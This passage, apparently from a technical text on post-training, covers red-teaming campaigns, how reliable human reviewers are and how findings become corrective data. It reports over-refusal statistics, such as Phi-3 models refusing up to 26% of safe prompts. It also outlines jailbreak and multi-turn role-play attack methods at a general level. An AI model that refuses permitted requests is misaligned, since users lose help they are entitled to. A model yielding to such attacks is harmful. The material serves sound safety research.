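failures per conversation in use = share of conversations of this kind × failure rate within them

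Suppose 35% of a red-teamer's attempts to cause a failure on some topic succeed, and one in 10,000 real conversations raises the topic in a similar way. The failure would then occur in about 35 of every million conversations. Someone who read 3,000 random conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A red-teamer might find it in an afternoon, but would need usage data to estimate how often it happens. That estimate could quickly go out of date if people began sharing a way to cause the failure.

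A campaign with no findings is also hard to interpret. Suppose 50 testers make 6,000 attempts and find nothing. Their attempts are not a random sample of what people might try, so the developer can't use the 3/n rule, which would put an upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate. The developer knows only that these 50 people found no failure in the time they had.

Even a large campaign can leave obvious gaps. The models in Anthropic's 2022 campaign were trained partly on Python code, but none of the 38,961 attacks tested whether the models would write harmful programs. In informal tests, Anthropic staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

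Two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered. If one finds 30 distinct failures, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four would be left. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures first. It also leaves out failures that neither team would think to look for.

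### Anthropic's 2022 campaign

Anthropic's campaign is old, but its published record is unusually complete. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who attacked an assistant in short conversations. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two answers gave them two chances to find a failure, and their choices provided comparisons for training a preference model. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

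The workers attacked models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version that wrote 16 answers and showed the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback

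The prompt with 14 examples gave little or no protection, although the same kind of prompt had worked well in earlier tests with fixed questions. The version that chose from 16 answers was the hardest to attack, but Anthropic's researchers thought this was partly because it gave evasive answers.

The results for reinforcement learning are less clear. According to the preference model's scores, these models became harder to attack as they grew, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Reinforcement learning had trained the models to get high scores from that same preference model, so the scores may have overstated their safety. The human ratings are also imperfect, but they are more independent of the training.

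Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Three reviewers then read each conversation in a random sample of 1,000, under 3% of the total, and judged whether the attack had worked. In this sample, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics, but attempts to get advice on lying, cheating and other nonviolent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often. Counting attacks by topic would therefore have been a poor way to find where the models were weakest.

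Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks after filtering out possible personal information. It hoped that other researchers would use the data to build safety classifiers and study red-teaming, and noted that it had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworker pay alone. It also recognised that the data could be used to train a harmful model. Its researchers consulted academics and people at three other companies about the release, but wrote that they would have preferred to make the decision in a neutral forum.

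### The size of other campaigns

The effort behind most red-teaming campaigns is hard to measure. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from the early 2020s, including Anthropic's, tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and a public event at the DEF CON security conference. Two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before a release. Crowdworkers and people at the public event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. None of the developers or organisers disclosed the full cost. Calendar time is also a weak measure of effort, since six months could mean two people working occasionally or fifty working full time.

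Public competitions can collect far more attempts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed an organiser who said one competition had produced more than two million interactions. That figure counts chats, not confirmed failures. Reading each chat for one minute would take more than 33,000 hours, and the organiser said hiring people to do this was infeasible. At that scale, the number of confirmed findings depends heavily on an automatic grader.

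The most useful figures for comparing red-teaming campaigns would be the number of testers, hours worked, attempts, and distinct confirmed findings. A developer that reports two million attempts and no confirmed findings could have a very safe model, or testers who repeated the same few ideas.

### Who does the testing

Developers can hire experts or recruit a crowd, and some use other models as testers. Experts often get more time and sometimes get access to versions without safeguards, but the developer usually picks them, and its choices shape what they look for. Ahmad and colleagues add that seeing a model early may give outside experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Crowds bring in more people, but short paid tasks reward quick successes. Feffer and colleagues found no campaign that gave a crowd open instructions along with plenty of time and resources, which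 might have combined some of the advantages of experts and crowds.

A diverse crowd is also hard to recruit. Of the 115 Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white, one identified as Hispanic and none reported being under 25. Anthropic also told workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was sensible, but it probably reduced testing on the most distressing topics. Child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects in the reviewed sample.

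In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* introduced an External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft argues that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply. The alliance funds 18 university labs across six continents and includes a network of specialists who can take part in red-teaming directly.

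The specialist network is closer to a campaign than the university funding is. The universities can spend their gifts as they choose, and Microsoft has not asked for particular results. The amounts known so far are also small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its own group. That could pay for a useful study, but not for regular testing of every new model in many languages.

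There is still a strong case for testers with local knowledge. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they had asked a model whether long phone use would affect their eyesight. In English, the model warned that it would inevitably ruin their vision and made a sarcastic remark about going blind. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged them to keep using the phone. A tester who read only one of the languages would have missed one of these bad answers. Another practitioner, who was working abroad, found it hard to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law was different at home.

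Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, in which a model answers one prompt, and participants tended to assess harm for people in general instead of for groups such as children or older adults. They could therefore miss an answer that is harmless to most adults but dangerous to a child, or a problem that develops over a long conversation.

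Only three of the 22 participants worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to academic research than to company red teams. Many also worked on automated attacks. Their datasets still matter to developers, because a team that reuses a dataset also adopts its creators' choices. One participant concentrated on illegal advice because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. This choice is reasonable for one project, but if many later projects reuse the dataset, they will all test fake news less.

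### Criticism and later practice

Feffer and colleagues argue that "red-teaming" covers too many activities for the term alone to reassure anyone. In the six cases they examined, the goals ranged from finding specific national security risks to finding any harmful behaviour. The methods in 104 research papers included writing prompts by hand and attacking a model's training data. They warn that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without necessarily protecting them.

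Their criticism of what happens after the exercises matters more for post-training. All six exercises found problems, but there was no standard way to report what the developer changed or whether the change worked. Only half made examples of harmful behaviour public, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Internal testers may hesitate to recommend stopping a release, and external testers usually have no power to stop one.

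The evidence is limited because Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, and a company may fix a failure without announcing it. Releasing a model after red-teaming is not a sign of neglect if the developer fixed the problems first. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. As a remedy, they propose a list of questions for planning and reporting a campaign, including who must carry out each fix, how that person will check that it worked, and who will hold them accountable.

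Ahmad and colleagues answer part of the criticism in OpenAI's later account. They agree that red-teaming is not enough on its own, and they describe how a tester's record becomes the basis for a policy decision and then for a repeatable test. The GPT-4o voice problem shows that a finding can lead to a specific change. But the company selected these examples, so they do not show what proportion of its findings led to a fix.

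Definitions of harm remain a problem in published red-teaming research. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition and only five had developed their own. Using someone else's definition is often sensible because it makes results easier to compare. But researchers who adopt a grader without checking what it counts as harmful may send a training team unimportant failures and miss important ones.

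Accountability is also unresolved. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers responsible for the risks it uncovers. Without these, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether a finding is serious enough to delay the release.

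## How reliable reviewers' judgements are

The 3/n bound assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they read. Reviewers miss some because they are tired or hurried, or because the defect is hard to see. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the share of defects that reviewers recognise when they read them.

### Correcting for missed defects

If a share p of the conversations are defective and a reviewer recognizes a defective one with probability s, the reviewer finds a defect in a random conversation with probability s × p. After n reads that find no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate is therefore 3/(s × n), so n reads count as only about s × n reads by a reviewer who catches every defect.

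| Reviewer sensitivity | Clean reads needed to rule out a 0.01% defect rate | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 90% | 33,000 | 1,700 hours |
| 70% | 43,000 | 2,100 hours |
| 50% | 60,000 | 3,000 hours |

The same correction applies when reviewers do find defects. If they catch 70% of defects and find 14 in a random sample, the sample probably contained about 20.

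An average sensitivity can hide kinds of defect that a reviewer never notices, though. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common kinds of defect, and a reviewer always catches seven but never the other three. The average is 70%, but the reviewer could read all million conversations without finding any defects of those three kinds.

Two reviewers lower the bound more by reading different conversations than by reading the same ones, although some overlap helps show how consistent they are. If each catches 70% of defects and their misses are unrelated, together they would catch 91% of the defects in conversations they both read. Reading the same 15,000 conversations would therefore be equivalent to about 13,700 perfect reads, while reading 15,000 different ones each would be equivalent to 21,000.

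Reviewers also flag conversations that are fine. If they wrongly flag 1% of good conversations and the true defect rate is 0.1%, 1,000 reads will produce about ten false alarms and at most one or two real defects. A second person should check each flagged conversation before anyone acts on it, which takes little time because so few are flagged.

### Planting known defects

A developer can measure sensitivity by mixing conversations with known defects into those that reviewers read. The team can take defective conversations confirmed in earlier audits, or rewrite good ones to break a particular principle, and insert them at random positions. Reviewers may know that some conversations are planted, but not which ones. Afterwards the team counts how many planted conversations the reviewers caught, and removes all the planted ones before training.

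If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted defects, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, but anything from about 56% to 81% is plausible. A cautious developer would use 56%, which raises the number of conversations reviewers need to read in the example above from 43,000 to about 54,000. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 planted defects, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%.

A test of reviewers that uses planted flaws is only as good as the flaws chosen. A reviewer may catch every crude insult and still miss a plausible but wrong medication dose. Flaws taken from earlier audits are also probably easier to catch than average, because somebody has already caught them.

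Many annotation projects use check questions, which can expose someone who isn't reading at all but show little about how a careful person handles a difficult case. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label quotations from community discussions by theme, and mixed two check questions into each set of 20. For the discussions held in New York, they chose questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of the checks, but one or two of the 15 earlier annotators (7% to 13%) had also dissented on each question, so the failures don't necessarily indicate carelessness.

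### Agreement between reviewers

Testing reviewers with planted defects requires a right answer, and many qualities have no obvious one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that training on human feedback is thought to be particularly useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, people can tell that a reply is condescending without being able to write a test for it. Developers therefore often measure whether reviewers agree with one another.

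Raw agreement can be very flattering when most of the data is fine. In this example, two reviewers have read the same 1,000 conversations:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 conversations, or 94%. But two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, mostly by both passing the same conversations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

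kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, and chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had flagged half of the conversations, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 94% would have given a kappa of 0.88. For rare defects, the table of both reviewers' judgements is worth reporting too, because here it shows that the second reviewer confirmed only 20 of the first reviewer's 50 flags.

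Experts also disagree about sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reported that experts who rated the model's answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

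If those are raw percentages, their meaning depends on how often the experts approved of an answer. Kappa would be between about 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved of half the answers, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%. Either way, one clinician's verdict on one answer is weak evidence. Averages over many answers can still be informative, because random disagreement affects old and new models alike and would tend to hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that its changes reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

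High agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right, because two reviewers with the same blind spot will both miss a defect and agree that it isn't there.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and different values

Suppose 100 people rate the same conversation and 30 call it harmful. They may have been guessing, or they may belong to two groups that judge differently, with 6 of 60 people objecting in one group and 24 of 40 in the other. A majority vote would pass the conversation in both cases.

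Asking the same people again later helps separate these cases. Careless raters often contradict their earlier answers, while people with a settled view usually repeat it. Developers can also check whether the disagreement is related to the raters' backgrounds, if they have enough ratings for each conversation.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 101,286 ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. Race and gender together helped predict how people rated safety, and the effects were particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters from every racial and ethnic group reacted more strongly to more harmful conversations, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to the degree of harm. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern. The pattern doesn't show which group is right,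 and group averages are a poor guide to how any individual will rate.

The raters a developer hires can therefore change the result. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the people who supplied preference labels for an early Anthropic assistant in 2022. All were in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic favoured the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. This probably let in some careless work, but dropping everyone who often disagreed with the majority would also have removed people with a consistent minority view.

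Reviewers sometimes disagree because their instructions are inconsistent. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic. One of them said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Even careful raters will disagree if they follow different versions of a rule, so hiring better raters won't help.

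The remedy for disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. Carelessness calls for more time, training or raters, and contradictory instructions need rewriting. If reviewers disagree because of their values, the developer has to decide whose judgement the principle should follow and cannot settle this by collecting more ratings.

### When defects are rare

People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking sooner.

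A miss rate of 30% means a sensitivity of 70%. Applying that figure to synthetic data would be a mistake, because searching an image is very different from reading a conversation, and defects in a training set may be far rarer than one in a hundred.

Some evidence comes from text, though not from synthetic training data. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found that people handling emails were worse at spotting malicious ones when these were rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found that people rejected ambiguous research proposals more often as clearly unethical ones became less common. Reviewers of a very clean dataset might therefore miss real defects and also start flagging harmless oddities.

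The rarity of natural defects also complicates the use of planted ones. If 5% of a reviewer's conversations are plants and the natural defect rate is 0.1%, the reviewer sees defects about fifty times as often as usual and may be more alert. The measured sensitivity may therefore be too high for work without plants. The simplest solution is to always include plants. This could also improve reviewers' performance. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short periods when targets were common, with immediate feedback, helped people keep finding them when they became rare again.

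Directed review has a similar advantage. In the earlier example, 4.5% of the conversations the AI grader flagged had defects, compared with 0.1% of the whole set. Reviewers may catch a larger share of the defects in the flagged group because they see defects more often there.

### Seeing the AI's verdict first

Reviewers often see an AI grader's verdict before they give their own. This can help them notice a problem, but it can also lead them to accept whatever the grader decided.

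Schroeder and colleagues tested how labels suggested by a language model affect human annotators, using 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked without help, and others saw the suggestions as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form. The suggestions did not make people faster. In the main experiment, people took 54 seconds per quotation without help and 66 to 79 seconds with it, although those with help also had to rate the suggestions. People with help felt more confident, and they adopted the suggested labels often enough to change the overall results significantly.

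When the researchers used these assisted labels to grade the models, measured performance rose because people had moved towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved. The failure rate on the check questions did not change significantly, so a developer relying on those questions would not have noticed this shift.

The task had several defensible answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the assisted labels were worse. The effect may also differ for clear errors, such as code that doesn't run. Whether help from a grader is worthwhile depends on which defects the reviewer would have caught alone. Suppose a sample contains 100 defects, of which the grader flags 80:

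| | Caught among the 80 the grader flagged | Caught among the 20 the grader missed | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer working alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Reviewer who sees the verdict first | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The second reviewer is more accurate overall, but the grader has already flagged 80 defects, and the developer mainly needs a person to find the other 20. The grader and the independent reviewer together catch 94 defects, compared with 84 for the grader and the second reviewer.

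Copying the grader's verdicts does even more damage when the developer uses reviewers' labels to correct the grader's estimate. In the earlier flattery example, the grader flagged 30% of conversations. Reviewers checked 1,000 and found 40 false alarms and 10 misses, which brought the estimate down to 27%. If they had seen the verdicts first and accepted half of those mistakes, they would have reported 20 false alarms and 5 misses, and the estimate would have been 28.5%, with an interval from 27.5% to 29.5%. That interval is narrower than the original and excludes 27%, so copying the grader's errors would have made the audit look more precise.

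A written explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can be persuasive and wrong. Many of the model's critiques in Constitutional AI were inaccurate. It is safer for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the grader's. The clinicians in the rubric study described earlier worked in roughly this order, and looked again only where at least two AI graders disagreed with them. Their first marks are better for measuring the graders, because the final marks are biased towards the graders, as nobody rechecks an answer that the clinician and the graders all got wrong.

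### Time, pay and expertise

Reviewers' working conditions also affect what they can catch. In 2023, six Google contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Their instructions were convoluted and some deadlines were as short as three minutes, according to the extract in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that they were paid as little as $14 an hour.

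AI raters later interviewed by the Guardian had similar complaints, including vague instructions, little training and medical questions they were not qualified to judge. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises their accounts. Its writer, who had done the same kind of work for several contractors, also found the time allowed too short. These accounts come from people who chose to speak to reporters or write about the work. They show what the job can be like but not how many bad ratings result.

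Short deadlines are sometimes the better choice. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of defects in three minutes per conversation and 90% in six. In an hour, the reviewer can read 20 conversations quickly, equivalent to 14 perfect reads, or ten slowly, equivalent to nine. Fast reading therefore gives a tighter bound on the defect rate. But if a reviewer has to look up a medication dose to know that it is wrong, a three-minute limit may reduce the chance of catching that kind of defect to almost zero, and reading more conversations won't make up for it.

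Higher pay doesn't necessarily make reviewing less tedious. According to Tom's Hardware, the Project Lily reviewer earned more than $50 an hour and still described the work as "very rote". Reviewers on that project flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check factual accuracy, so their approval of an answer is not evidence that it is true.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

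Workers interviewed by New Scientist also described the practice at companies other than OpenAI, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One said that only the most careless people get caught. Another had used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. A third started by using AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income.

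Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI raters use AI to do their work. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports an older estimate that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work in a crowdsourcing study. The task in that study was summarising text, which people may be more tempted to hand to AI than a quick choice between two answers.

Contractors' use of AI is also hard to catch. The people who review OpenAI contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or any other AI. Cox reports that they look for repetitive words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Speed may be the only one of these clues available when a contractor submits a rating without a written critique.

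A rater who secretly uses a chatbot causes the same problem as one who sees the grader's verdict first, except that the developer doesn't know. The developer records the judgement as human and treats it as independent of the models that wrote and graded the data. If the chatbot misses the same errors as those models, the check confirms their mistakes. If two raters use the same chatbot, their agreement will probably rise, so a higher kappa can mean that the check has become worse.

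Raters who don't try are easier to deal with. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that it mattered much among hundreds of other raters. That may be right for preference labels, where the majority can outvote a few such raters. Spot-checks are more vulnerable because often only one person reads each conversation. Still, random answers lower agreement and fail planted checks, so the developer has a good chance of noticing them.

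Planted defects won't reveal that a rater is using a chatbot if AI graders can catch most of them. If an AI grader would catch 80 of 100 planted defects, a rater who pastes every conversation into a similar chatbot will score about 80%, better than an honest reviewer who catches 70%. The developer should therefore include many defects that people have confirmed but AI graders have missed. An honest reviewer will catch some of these, while a rater who relies on a similar model will catch very few.

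## How a finding becomes new training data

A finding describes one conversation with one version of a model. To correct the model, developers usually turn findings into new examples that show how it should have answered, and use this corrective data in the next round of training. One new example among a million would change very little, so developers need many, and other models write most of this data too. Any mistake in a finding then appears in every example based on it.

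### Tracing a failure to its cause

Once a second person has confirmed the earlier finding about the marathon plan for a user with chest pain, staff look for similar findings, such as a diet plan for someone who keeps fainting. Together, these suggest that the model overlooks symptoms when the user is asking about something else. Defining the problem as "marathon plans" will make the fix too narrow, while defining it as "health" will mean that most of the new examples cover requests the model already handles well.

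The team also needs to check whether the existing training data caused the problem. If the data contains 600 exercise plans that ignore symptoms, adding 50 good ones still leaves twelve bad examples for every good one, so the team should remove or rewrite the 600. If the data contains nothing similar, new examples are the obvious remedy. If the examples follow a principle that is wrong, the team has to change the principle before generating new ones.

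*WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan et al., 2026) describes a similar process for a Tencent model that locates objects in images. After each round of training, the team groups the model's errors, removes duplicates and reviews representative cases. If the training label was right, the team keeps it and may show the model more images of that kind. If the label was wrong, the team corrects or regenerates it. Cases that reviewers cannot resolve stay out of training. The team also records how each label was made, so reviewers who find one bad label can look for others from the same source. Conversations are harder to sort this way, because people agree more easily on whether a box surrounds the right car than on whether an answer was too blunt.

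### Writing variants and answers

Next, a model writes variants of each finding. For the marathon case, it might change the sport, the symptom and the user's age, or have the user mention the pain ten messages before asking for a plan. Without this variety, the model being trained might learn to recommend a doctor only when a user mentions a marathon.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a safety dataset of 262,000 examples that began with researchers reading about 200 jailbreaks. Ordinary chatbot users had written the jailbreaks, and the researchers identified 35 tactics in them. GPT-4 used these as a starting point to search nearly 17,000 prompts and found about 5,700 distinct tactics. Models then used the tactics to write many of the dataset's prompts, and wrote all of its answers.

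Someone also has to decide what a good answer looks like. In the marathon case, a good answer would tell the user to see a doctor before training further and offer to help with a plan afterwards. A flat refusal would be safer than the original answer but not very helpful. For preference training, the team can pair the good answer with the bad one from the finding.

The preferred answer in a preference dataset is not always good enough to imitate. WildTeaming fine-tuned one model on existing public safety data, including preferred answers from such datasets. Direct harmful requests succeeded against it 66% of the time, compared with 59% for a model with no safety data. The paper suggests that many of the preferred answers were better than the alternative but still not good. The researchers also found that a general training set contained answers that began with a refusal and then complied,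 so they removed its refusals before adding their own.

### Checking the variants

If a developer has 200 findings and a model writes 50 variants of each, the result is 10,000 training examples. If 10% of the findings are wrong, perhaps because a red-teamer misunderstood the policy, those 20 findings produce 1,000 examples that teach the wrong lesson. Reviewing the findings again at three minutes each would take ten hours and could prevent all 1,000 bad examples, while reviewing every variant at the same pace would take 500 hours.

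The error rate can be higher than 10%. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid contractors to write story endings that described an injury but that an AI filter would accept as injury-free. Contractors were supposed to submit an ending only if they believed it described an injury. Other people then labelled the 1,492 examples used for training and judged that only 46% described one.

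Correct findings can also produce bad variants. A model rewriting the marathon request might change "chest pain" to "sore calves" but keep the urgent advice to see a doctor. Training on that example teaches a model to be alarmist. Liang and colleagues faced the same problem with images. Changing a search from "red car" to "blue car" only creates an example of a missing object if there is no blue car in the picture, so they check the whole image.

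Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase the contractors' examples and kept the paraphrases that the filter still accepted. People judged only 21% of the resulting 12,514 training examples injurious, less than half the rate for the originals. The selection method probably lowered the rate, because a paraphrase that accidentally removes the injury easily passes an injury filter. People labelled every paraphrase, so the harmless ones could still serve as examples of safe text. If the researchers had assumed that every paraphrase described an injury, about 9,900 would have been mislabelled.

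Variants therefore need their own spot-check, even when people have confirmed every finding. A simple random sample of 200 from the 10,000 examples would have about a 36% chance of missing all 50 variants of any particular finding. Reading one randomly chosen variant of each finding takes the same time and covers every finding. This would reveal any finding whose variants are all wrong, but could easily miss one with only a few bad variants.

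### Adding acceptable look-alikes

Corrective data can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses acceptable requests. If every training example that mentions a weapon ends in a refusal, the model may start refusing questions about museum swords. To prevent this, developers add acceptable requests that resemble the harmful ones, along with helpful answers.

WildTeaming tested how much these look-alikes matter by fine-tuning versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on general data plus different parts of the paper's safety dataset. The dataset contained direct harmful requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless look-alikes of each kind.

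| Safety data added | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests and their look-alikes | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and their look-alikes | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |

Without the look-alikes, the model blocked slightly more jailbreaks but refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled them. XSTest, the usual public benchmark for over-refusal, would not have revealed this. The model trained only on harmful requests refused 10.0% of its 250 safe prompts that can sound dangerous, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds. XSTest uses direct questions, but the over-refusal mostly affected harmless requests written in the elaborate style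 of a jailbreak. Look-alikes therefore have to resemble the particular corrective data in training and in testing.

The table also shows that a fix can be narrow. Training on direct requests did little against jailbreaks, and about a fifth of direct requests still succeeded after training on jailbreaks. The jailbreaks and their look-alikes in the test came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the best results probably overstate how well the model would handle attacks written differently.

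### Mixing, retraining and retesting

Developers usually mix corrective data with general training data so that the model doesn't lose other skills. WildTeaming combined 200,000 safety examples with 300,000 general ones. The resulting model scored 6.29 out of 10 on one test of conversation, up from 5.84 with the general data alone, while its win rate on another fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.6%. In a smaller experiment, adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones made the model substantially safer, but reaching a high level of safety took up to 60,000.

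After retraining, the team has to test the model on cases it did not train on. If the team sets aside 20% of the 10,000 variants at random, each test case will share its finding with about 40 training examples. The model could then pass by learning those 200 situations without learning the general lesson. Setting aside whole findings before writing any variants is much safer. If the team started with 250 findings, it could keep 50 for testing and still have 200 to train on.

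Even then, if the team chose the 50 at random, a model that passes all of them could fail on up to 6% of similar findings, by the 3/n rule. Each test needs several repeats. The team should also test ordinary requests and acceptable requests that resemble the findings, since a model that refuses everything would pass all 50.

Held-out cases lose their value if the team keeps using them to decide what to fix. If the model fails on six cases and staff write new data about those six, the next score will probably improve, but the test has become part of the training process. Liang and colleagues monitor the model with a fixed set of images that they never train on. They also keep near-duplicates of an image together, so that one copy cannot end up in training and another in the test. For conversations, it also helps to have new red-teamers attack the retrained model, because they are less likely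 to repeat the attacks that shaped the data.

### Microsoft's Phi-3 cycle

Microsoft used this kind of loop for Phi-3, a family of small language models released in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle and divides it into five stages:

1. Staff assembled safety data from public datasets, some with new answers from GPT-4, and created additional datasets in response to the red team's reports.
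2. They mixed the safety data with standard preference datasets and used it in both fine-tuning and DPO.
3. They evaluated several versions of each model and chose which ones to send to the red team.
4. Microsoft's central AI red team, which worked independently of the training team, attacked those versions.
5. Staff used the evaluations and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, which guided the next round of safety training.

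The team repeated the cycle several times. The red team took its harm categories from a company-wide standard. These did not necessarily match the categories in the training data, so the red team had a better chance of finding gaps. It played two kinds of user, one who asked directly for harmful content and one who tried common jailbreaks. It automated many of the attacks and much of the scoring, and used GPT-4 for some of the longer conversations. People checked the automated scores and manually carried out the attacks that started with innocent questions and gradually escalated.

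Microsoft used the red team's prompts to test the models before and after several rounds, and harmful responses fell by an average of 75%. This is good evidence that the models improved on those attacks, but it may be much weaker evidence about other attacks. The training team had built datasets from the red team's reports, so the training data may have closely resembled the test. Like any red-team success rate, the figure also doesn't measure how often users encountered harmful answers, because the red team had written the prompts to cause failures.

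It also cannot show how much the human findings contributed, because the safety-trained models had learned from public datasets too and benefited from several rounds of evaluation. To isolate the findings' effect, Microsoft would have had to train another version without the datasets made from the red team's reports and test both versions on new attacks.

The final models also refused many acceptable requests. These are their results on XSTest, along with those of an earlier Phi model and a Llama 3 model from Meta:

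| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft presents this as a known trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. That trade-off is a fair general pattern, but Llama 3 refused more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini and about a tenth as many of the safe ones, so Phi-3-mini's level of safety did not require so much over-refusal. The table is not enough to tell whether data from the red team's findings caused the over-refusal, because the models differed in many other ways.

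For Phi-3.5 later that year, Microsoft added manual red-teaming by fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The larger Phi-3.5 model they tested usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages, but role-play over several turns still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. The tests showed that the cycle had not made the models safe against multi-turn attacks, which gave Microsoft a specific weakness to work on.

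### A controlled test with human attackers

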